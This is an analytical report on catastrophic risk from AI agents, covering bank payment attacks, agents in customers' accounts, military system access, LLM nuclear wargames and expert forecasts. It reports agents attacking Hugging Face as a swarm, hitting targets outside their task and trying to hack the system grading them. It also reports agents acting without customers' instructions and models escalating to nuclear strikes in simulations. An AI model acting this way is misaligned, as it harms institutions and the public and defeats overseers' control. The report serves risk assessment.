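Lloyd's describes 3.32% as the chance over the next five years but also equates it with a once-in-30-years event, which is inconsistent. An event that happens once in 30 years has about a 16% chance of happening in any five-year period, and a 3.32% chance over five years would mean roughly once in 150 years. The expected loss of $140 billion could therefore be for five years or for one. If the stated frequencies are right, it is for one year, and the risk is about five times greater. Citations of the probability are ambiguous unless they say which period they assume.

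Lloyd's does not say in its announcement how long payments would stop, so the dollar figures are hard to check. It also benefits when companies take the danger seriously, because it handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums. That is not a reason to dismiss the estimate, especially since Lloyd's does not present the attack as likely. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the British government judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

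Unlike the other model, the New York Fed's model has a visible mechanism and uses data on real payments. But its main result is a share of bank assets under strain, and converting that into a loss would require many further assumptions. A single worst-case figure from combining the two models would therefore have little support.

### What speed and numbers would change

Neither team built its model for AI agents. An attack that stops a bank from making payments for a day does the same damage whoever carries it out, so agents would mainly change which attacks are feasible and how many happen at once.

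The results for small banks are the most relevant to AI agents. A human team would struggle to run 24 intrusions on the same day, whereas about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Small banks also generally have less money for security than the largest ones. But the attackers would have to choose the right 24 banks for that day, and every attack would have to succeed. If each had an independent 80% chance, all 24 would succeed less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers could target more banks than they needed, though each extra attempt would give defenders another chance to notice.

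The impact of an attack also depends on its timing. Eisenbach and colleagues found that an attack on a predictably busy day, such as one with heavy seasonal payments, has about 11% more impact than one on an average day. The increase is 25% if the attacker has private knowledge of when the target bank sends its largest payments. An agent could search the bank's stolen payment records for this information much faster than a person could. On the worst possible day the increase is 63%, but choosing that day would require detailed knowledge of the whole network. Timing matters mainly for misuse, because an agent that entered a payment system while pursuing some other task would have no reason to wait for a busy day.

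Speed could also help defenders. In the model, hoarding builds up during the day as more banks notice that money is missing. If banks used agents to manage their cash, those agents might stop payments within minutes of a rumour and make a shortage worse. They might also identify the bank in trouble and stop paying only that bank, which would keep cash moving among the rest. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

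In the Lloyd's scenario, cheaper attacks would first raise the probabilities of the three versions. Doubling all three probabilities would double the expected loss, to about $280 billion, and leave the $3.5 trillion figure unchanged. Agents that attacked many targets together might also make the more severe versions relatively more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from the major version to the extreme one would add $138 billion to the expected loss, about as much as doubling all three probabilities. Estimates of the average damage are therefore very sensitive to the probability of the extreme version, for which there is the least evidence.

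Regulators are worried about the same combination. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions. In August 2026 he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies that the most immediate concern AI raises for finance is the effect of the most advanced models on cyber risk. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (2026), such models may be able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system.

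Bailey asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of AI models as a priority. He asked financial firms to make sure they could respond and recover, and to attend to the resilience of their critical suppliers. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reports that he also told firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. The New York Fed's modeling supports that advice, because scenarios involving a shared supplier or groups of small banks are among its most troubling results.

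The FSB's summary gives no estimate of loss or probability, so the letter is evidence of how seriously a senior regulator takes the danger, but not of how large the danger is. The letter also covers dangers unrelated to agents. According to the FSB, Bailey warned that borrowing by investors, high share prices and optimism about AI could amplify a fall in the markets. A cyberattack during such a fall would probably do more damage than the same attack in a calm month. The New York Fed's finding that banks with less stable funding are more likely to become impaired is consistent with this.

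### Customers' agents inside bank accounts

Some customers have already given AI agents access to their bank accounts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that major US banks had detected agents they had never approved. Typically, a customer had given an agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Some agents had also contacted call centres or apparently acted without the customer's instructions.

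In *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills told CBS News that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts, and that most were following their users' instructions. In one example of unapproved behaviour, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

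The evidence that agents have acted without customers' instructions is thin and comes from unnamed sources. Those sources also told Mills that many banks cannot tell whether a customer asked for what an agent did. Agents' access to accounts is better established and more worrying. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent using a customer's password has all of that customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. The agent may therefore be able to do anything the customer can do online, even if the customer only wanted help with a budget.

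JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup do not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts, and the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. All three allow or are developing narrower connections that let an agent see information but not move money. Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, let customers use agents at their own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 contain a similar rule for customers who give agents access despite the ban.

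Read-only access prevents direct theft through that connection. The new terms only move the loss from the bank to the customer. They might even increase the loss, since a bank that does not have to refund mistaken transfers has less reason to prevent them. But customers who know they will bear the loss may be less willing to share their passwords.

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, objected that agents acting with a customer's permission "are in no way cyberattacks". He favoured read-only access for banks that want limits, and agreed that full access with a customer's password was a different category of risk. He is right to distinguish authorised agents from attackers, but a bank that sees only a valid password cannot tell which one is using it.

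Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Customers would receive much of that money as interest, so banks would lose more than society would. The shift could still become dangerous if too much money moved too quickly.

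The largest banks are also planning how to secure accounts, keep essential systems working and restore customers' access after a disaster, as Mills reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (2026). Antena 3, a Romanian news channel citing the Axios article, reports that large banks took part in early tests of Anthropic's Mythos model to learn what such attacks might look like, but that it is unclear how much the federal government has planned for a crisis that hits banks and AI companies together.

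Plans to restore access can greatly reduce the severity of an attack, although they do not keep an agent out. In the New York Fed's model, the shortage of cash grows about eightfold between the first day and the fifth, so a bank that can pay again on the second day prevents most of the shortage. These plans help less if a bank cannot trust its records, because letting customers withdraw money based on incorrect balances would add to the damage.

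### How much agents would have to move to match the Silicon Valley Bank run

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), many of them technology companies, withdrew about $42 billion on March 9, 2023, or about 25% of the bank's roughly $170 billion in deposits. They asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank that morning. Worried customers with online banking were able to cause this run without any known involvement of AI agents.

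The share of a bank's deposits that agents would withdraw in a day is

w = d × p × m

where *d* is the share of deposits in accounts from which agents can move money, *p* is the share of those deposits whose agents act that day, and *m* is the share of the balance that each agent moves. To match SVB, *w* has to reach 25%.

| Agents that act that day (*p*) | Share of balance moved (*m*) | Deposits that agents must be able to move (*d*) |
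|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 63% |
| 25% | 80% | Impossible, because it would take 125% |

If agents controlled only 10% of a bank's deposits, they could not match the run even by emptying every one of those accounts. The first row requires every agent to act on the same day. That seems unlikely with millions of separate customers, but less so if most of them use the same assistant, because one product change or alarming news story could prompt all the agents at once.

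Transfer caps make the run harder. Suppose a bank has 5 million customers with average deposits of $20,000, or $100 billion in total, and lets each customer transfer up to $5,000 a day online. If all 5 million had agents that moved the maximum, $25 billion would leave in a day, which only just matches SVB's 25%. If one customer in five had an agent, at most $5 billion could leave each day. Emptying those accounts would take at least four days and remove only 20% of the bank's deposits, and staff would have time to lower the cap or arrange a loan. SVB's customers were mostly companies, which hold larger balances and have higher transfer limits, so a few thousand agents working for company treasurers could contribute more to a run than millions working for households.

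Deposit insurance might do less to prevent withdrawals by agents than withdrawals by frightened people. The US government insures deposits up to $250,000, and about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw before others did. An agent looking for higher interest would move an insured deposit as readily as an uninsured one. The bank could keep the money by paying more, but raising the rate on $100 billion from 0.1% to 3.3% would cost it an extra $3.2 billion a year. Agents seeking higher interest would have less reason to hurry than panicked customers, so their withdrawals would probably be spread over weeks unless something synchronised them.

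The $42 billion was a withdrawal, not a loss, because the customers still had their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US deposits, at first estimated that SVB's failure would cost its fund about $20 billion.

The Fed can lend to a bank that has good assets but too little cash, which should have limited the damage. But SVB had not placed enough of its assets with the Fed in advance and could not move them in time. If agents compressed a similar run into a few hours, a bank would need to have the assets in place before the first withdrawal.

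## How access to military systems could lead to catastrophe

Armed forces have fewer ways than banks to undo a mistake. An agent with access to military systems could contribute to four harmful outcomes. Each requires other failures besides a break-in, and the last step usually depends on a person.

| Outcome | What has to happen after the agent gains access | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
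| Theft of secrets | The agent copies useful files out, and a hostile state gets them and acts on them | Limits on who can read what, separate networks, checks on outgoing data |
| Disrupted supplies or communications | The failure outlasts the reserves at a time when forces need them | Stocks, manual procedures, other radios and routes |
| False information reaching commanders | A commander believes it and acts before other evidence contradicts it | Independent sensors, sceptical staff, time to check |
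| Unauthorised use of weapons | The agent reaches the weapon's controls and passes the authorisation checks | Isolated equipment, codes, orders that need several people |

### What agents can reach in late 2026

The most detailed official information comes from the United States. In May 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026), and level 7 is a semi-official category above it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts at the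 time, while others were settling the details.

The department says it aims to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and help people make decisions. Its January 2026 strategy also includes an "Agent Network" for campaign planning, battle management and decision support, according to a Fudan University analysis of US military AI. An agent that helps plan a campaign may influence what a commander decides to attack, even though none of these uses puts an agent in charge of a weapon.

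By May, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. By July it had 1.7 million users, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

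The number of agents is a poor measure of the danger, because one of the uses Vincent mentions is filling in travel forms. Other agents do more consequential work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that one agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is also piloting agents that automate parts of the process for approving new software. An error by one of these agents could let insecure software onto networks that the agent never accesses.

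The platform does not include Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any purpose it considered lawful. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless". However the case ends, the dispute suggests that outsiders should not rely on suppliers' contracts to keep AI away from weapons.

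Much of what an assessor needs to know is classified. Official statements do not reveal which agents on the secret networks can change data or send instructions, which credentials they hold, or how often they fail, so outsiders cannot work out the agents' effective authority. This secrecy is reasonable because such details would help an attacker, but it also means that the lack of publicly known incidents on these networks is weak evidence that none has happened.

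### Stolen secrets and delayed supplies

Theft needs the fewest steps, since an agent only has to read a file and find a way to send it out. A criminal using Claude Code has already obtained export-controlled defence files, as described earlier. The harm depends on who gets the information. In 2015, the US government disclosed that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records covering 21.5 million people. This was a serious loss for American intelligence, but it didn't start a war, and nobody has put a convincing figure on the damage. A theft would probably lead to catastrophe only if a state concluded from the stolen information that it could attack and win. It might conclude this if it learned where another country's missile submarines were, but their locations are among the secrets governments guard most closely.

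An agent can also create a secret by combining facts that are less sensitive on their own. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected, and someone asks it which units are most likely to struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is a list of weak points that no single document contained. An agent kept off classified networks may therefore still have information that ought to be classified.

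In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to help manage how information is classified, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If such a system classified a document at too low a level, secret information could leak without anyone breaking in.

The severity of a disruption depends mostly on when it happens and how large the forces' reserves are. Suppose a brigade holds three days of fuel, and an agent falsifies delivery records and delays the next trucks. A two-day delay does no harm, but a four-day delay leaves the brigade's vehicles without fuel for a day, which would be embarrassing during an exercise and could be deadly during an attack.

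Attackers know that the timing of a disruption matters. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some on a service that Ukraine's military used. Western governments blamed Russia. Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate and kept fighting. As with attacks on banks, timing matters mainly in cases of misuse.

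### False warnings in 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live warning system at the North American air defence command, and its computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Air crews scrambled fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles and found nothing.

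The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on September 26, 1983. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported the alert as a false alarm. Ground radar data later supported his judgment. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

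Petrov did not control any missiles, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war is therefore slightly overstated. But his superiors would have had only minutes to decide, at a time of severe tension.

In both cases, people had a second source of evidence and some reason to doubt the first. An agent could weaken this protection by falsifying several sources so that they agreed, but it would first need to get into separate, closely guarded systems. An accidental error seems more plausible. The Pentagon wants AI to combine data for its commanders, and an agent that turns five reports into one summary might leave out the one that disagrees. The commander would then lose the independent check even though the radar was working.

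People can also misread correct data. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain took it for a fighter. This would be level 4 (severe) on the MIT harm scale, even though no nuclear weapon was involved. Human judgement is a much better safeguard when people have several minutes and a reason for doubt than when they think they are about to die.

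### Whether an agent could fire a weapon

The best public evidence on the security of weapon systems comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed security tests on weapons under development. Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found flaws that could have stopped a weapon from doing its job. They took control of systems with relatively simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Officials in charge of the weapons nevertheless told GAO their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

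These findings are alarming, but they don't show that an intruder could have fired a weapon, which may take more than controlling some of its computers. Engineers also still had time to fix the flaws before the weapons entered service, although they didn't always do so. According to one test report, a programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws identified earlier.

In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the Pentagon was testing its weapons more thoroughly and had given programmes better access to experts. But contracts for three of the five programmes it reviewed had contained no cyber security requirements when the Pentagon signed them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) focuses on cost and delay, and finds that the department still struggles to deliver new technology quickly. American weapons are probably better protected than they were in 2018, but attackers' tools have improved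 too, and no public test shows which has improved more.

Nuclear weapons have additional barriers. A launch order needs valid codes, and more than one person has to carry it out. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These barriers make it very unlikely that an agent could launch a missile by taking over a computer. They offer less protection against a bad decision by an American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. An agent might contribute to such a decision by misinforming the president's advisers.

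A machine's error is more likely to kill people in air defence, because operators may have only seconds to overrule it. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq misidentified a British and an American aircraft and shot them down, killing three airmen. The harm from such an accident is limited, but it could be much greater if the aircraft belonged to a nuclear-armed rival.

Requiring a human to approve each action helps only if that person considers the action carefully. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that officials may come to rely on an agent's advice and approve it with little thought, which would leave the agent effectively in charge. The software users who approved 93% of a coding agent's requests did so without the pressure of combat.

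### Language models in simulated wars

To find out what advice such an agent might give, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose from 27 types of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. They tested five models in three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each model in each scenario ten times, and the same model controlled all eight countries in a run.

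Their escalation score adds up points for each country's actions. The points follow the formula

points = 2ˣ − 4

where *x* runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear escalation. A peaceful gesture therefore scores −2, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. The steps grow because the team considered the move from conventional to nuclear violence much more serious than the move from threats to violence.

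No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days in any scenario. All the models built up their armed forces, and some made sudden jumps that the team could not predict. GPT-3.5's average score in the peaceful scenario rose by 156%, from 10.15 to 26.02. Rivera and colleagues report a 256% increase, but 256% is the final score as a percentage of the starting score.

| Model, peaceful scenario | Nuclear share of all actions | Average nuclear actions per run |
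|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

The percentages understate the problem, because GPT-3.5 took more than one nuclear action per simulated fortnight even though these made up only about one in 500 of its choices. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it," but it is a special case because it was never trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

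All five models are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and acknowledged that different instructions could have made the agents more or less aggressive.

### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, took the same approach with newer models and a more detailed game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the other two six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

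On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these options from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. A nuclear-level move also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made it would know that the escalation was unintended.

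| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Passed the "tactical use" threshold | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When a model made a nuclear-level move, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every game against a rival. With a stated deadline, it became far more aggressive, and the median of its highest move per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack). The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

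Sources apply the most often quoted figure, 95% (20 of 21 games), to different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats, while Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) applies it to the use of nuclear weapons. Payne gives 95% for both, but he counts every move scored at 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use, and some of those moves are only threats. Claude described one of its choices, scored at 850, as "staying below actual nuclear use". Models may therefore have used nuclear weapons in fewer than 95% of the games.

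The account of the three all-out wars needs a similar correction. In his main results, Payne reports that only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme moves, scored at 725 and 950, and the accident rule raised them to 1,000. But other passages of the paper describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out this inconsistency and notes that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to react to the accident.

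A more basic objection is that the models had nothing to lose. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher, suggested in comments quoted by Common Dreams that AI models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". The rules also rewarded aggression, so a model that threatened nuclear war may have been playing the game well. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again".

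Payne responds to part of this by arguing that three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain everything. That is a good argument against treating the results as pure role-play, but it does not show that any of the models would behave the same way in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues partly addressed the objection about stakes by telling their agents that the actions would have real consequences, though the agents may not have believed this.

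The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a deployed model would recommend a nuclear strike. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes how quickly the games led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. GPT-5.2's reversal under a deadline is more useful to an armed force, because real crises often have deadlines and a tester who had seen only the games without one would have called the model the safest of the three.

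### What the worst case would be

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, asked in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. Their study is a useful test of the top of a severity scale because it ignores most of the barriers. The team did not ask whether an AI system would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

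The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively lead to extinction, and then looked for one that did. For nuclear war, it assumed that an AI system could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It concluded that some people would most likely survive, for three reasons:

- People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all.
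- Even if the warheads hit the places with the most material to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- There are not enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

The team found plausible routes to extinction through engineered diseases and powerful greenhouse gases. It thought that in any scenario an AI system would need to have extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

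*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI system would not have to cause extinction quickly, because it would have unlimited time once people had permanently lost control. This is a fair criticism of RAND's conclusion about AI in general, but it matters less for nuclear war started by an agent in today's military systems. Such an agent would depend on people for electricity, computers and repairs, and the war would destroy much of that supply.

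An outcome can be unacceptable even if humanity survives it. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to do this. Both that war and a single nuclear explosion that killed just over a million people would be level 5 on the MIT harm scale. Ratings of military threats on this scale should therefore include the estimated number of deaths as well as the level.

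Vermeer's point about accidents also has limits, because an accident that does not cause extinction could still bring a country closer to nuclear war, as the false alarm of 1979 shows.

### Mistaken attribution, isolation and human control

Analysts disagree about whether any of this is likely. One view is that the main danger is how a government interprets an intrusion, whatever the agent was trying to do. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Russian or Chinese military network while looking for the answer to a test. Staff there detect an intrusion from the United States and have to guess whether it is espionage, a malfunction or preparation for an attack. If they guess wrong and respond in kind, the American government sees an unprovoked attack.

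Some satellites and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country may therefore mistake interference with them for the start of a nuclear attack, as James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, described in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), which Payne cites, adds that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and make the other side's behaviour harder to interpret.

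By contrast, RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* argues that such scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage a crisis, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk. The historical record mostly supports this view. Neither the theft of the background-check records nor the SolarWinds hack led to an armed response. A network intrusion seldom forces a leader to decide within minutes, as an incoming missile does.

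Isolation and human authorisation make it unlikely that an agent will launch a missile itself. They protect less well against mistaken attribution, because an agent's intrusion could alarm a government even if the agent never reached a weapon. But the intrusion would probably have to be discovered during a serious crisis to lead to catastrophe, and such crises are rare.

AI agents could make an intrusion into a military system during a nuclear crisis more likely. Suppose two nuclear powers spend 14 days of a decade in a crisis so tense that an intrusion could be disastrous. An intrusion on a random day has about a 0.4% chance of falling on one of those days. With 100 intrusions on different random days, the chance that at least one does is about 32%. These numbers are invented, and even in a crisis most leaders would probably wait for more evidence. But the number of careless agents matters,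 even if each one is very unlikely to cause a disaster.

Whether an incident becomes a catastrophe depends largely on how quickly the people who run an agent can recognise it as theirs and tell the other side. In 2026, OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack and 83 days to tell Australia's government about the Medicare break-in. Such delays could be too long in a military crisis, given that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days.

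## What experts expect and where they disagree

No AI agent has brought down a payment network or started a war, so the available probabilities of either are people's judgements rather than calculations from past cases. One systematic set of these comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which used the five levels of the MIT harm scale.

### The Delphi study's estimates

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. The survey listed 24 risks. Each expert rated only the ones they knew about and could revise those ratings in later rounds.

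For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels. An expert who expected moderate harm but feared much worse might put 60 points on level 3 and 15 on level 5. They did this for one future in which companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and another in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The published chance of catastrophe is the average share that experts put on level 5, which means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage of another kind by 2030.

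Five risks had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or deception | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
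| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The surveyed experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. With pragmatic measures, only five risks stayed at or above 10%, but none fell below 5%. For cyberattacks and weapons, the estimate fell from 21% to 12%, a drop of more than two-fifths. The survey did not specify the measures, so different experts may have imagined different ones, and a bank can't use the survey to decide which to adopt.

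When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included cyberattacks and weapons, more than chose any other risk. The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors.

### Why the 21% is hard to use

The 21% figure covers malware, autonomous weapons, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An expert who fears an engineered disease and one who fears an attack on banks both contribute to it, so it is not the chance that an agent will cripple a payment network. It includes only misuse, so an attack that nobody asked for, like the one on Hugging Face, would belong under dangerous capabilities or under misalignment, a separate risk that the experts gave about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe.

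Experts could also read the financial threshold in different ways. An expert who added up losses over the whole period would reach $100 billion at $20 billion a year, without expecting any single disaster.

An average can hide wide disagreement. If four out of five experts say 5% and the fifth says 85%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic level is.

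Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks into one overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask about that chance and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If 18 of the risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If the same disaster lay behind all of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

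The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. The team chose members for their knowledge of AI risk, and they had no track record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) did. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

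The last round also ended eight months before the Hugging Face attack. That attack would probably raise most experts' estimates of what agents can do without direction. Its effect on their estimates of severity is less clear, because the roughly 700 agents involved did little lasting damage even though some had administrator-level access. The study shows that many specialists took the possibility of catastrophe seriously in 2025, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

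### Dario Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much shorter timescale in an essay on September 12, 2026. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). The swarm would use a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

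The passages quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* contain the steps of his argument:

1. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a collective, hit targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.
2. The economic damage was minimal, but a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.
3. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.
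4. AI is improving at an accelerating rate, so the more capable swarm could exist within 6 to 12 months.
5. The potential damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

Good evidence supports most of the first and third steps, though Amodei overlooks the few agents that refused to take part when he describes them as "fanatically devoted". Fast improvement is also well documented. The argument is weaker when it moves from a more capable swarm to control of the whole internet. The July agents held their access at Hugging Face for about two days, and Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few specifics about how a later swarm would get from there to every other network. He also didn't show in that passage how he arrived at the dollar figure. Even $200 billion would be about 20 times the usual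 damage estimate for NotPetya.

Amodei described what a swarm could do but gave no probability that one would do it. He could be right about the capability even if no attack has happened by September 2027.

Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* notes that sceptics may see such warnings as "pre-listing theatrics", since OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public and a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. But Amodei used the essay to call for slower development, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access. Both could hurt his company, although a slowdown that also bound its rivals might benefit it. Whatever his motives, whether the missing steps are feasible is a separate question.

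### What people in the industry expect

Many AI industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of the Axios article. Company officials thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off access to financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Some were planning for the public anger that would follow.

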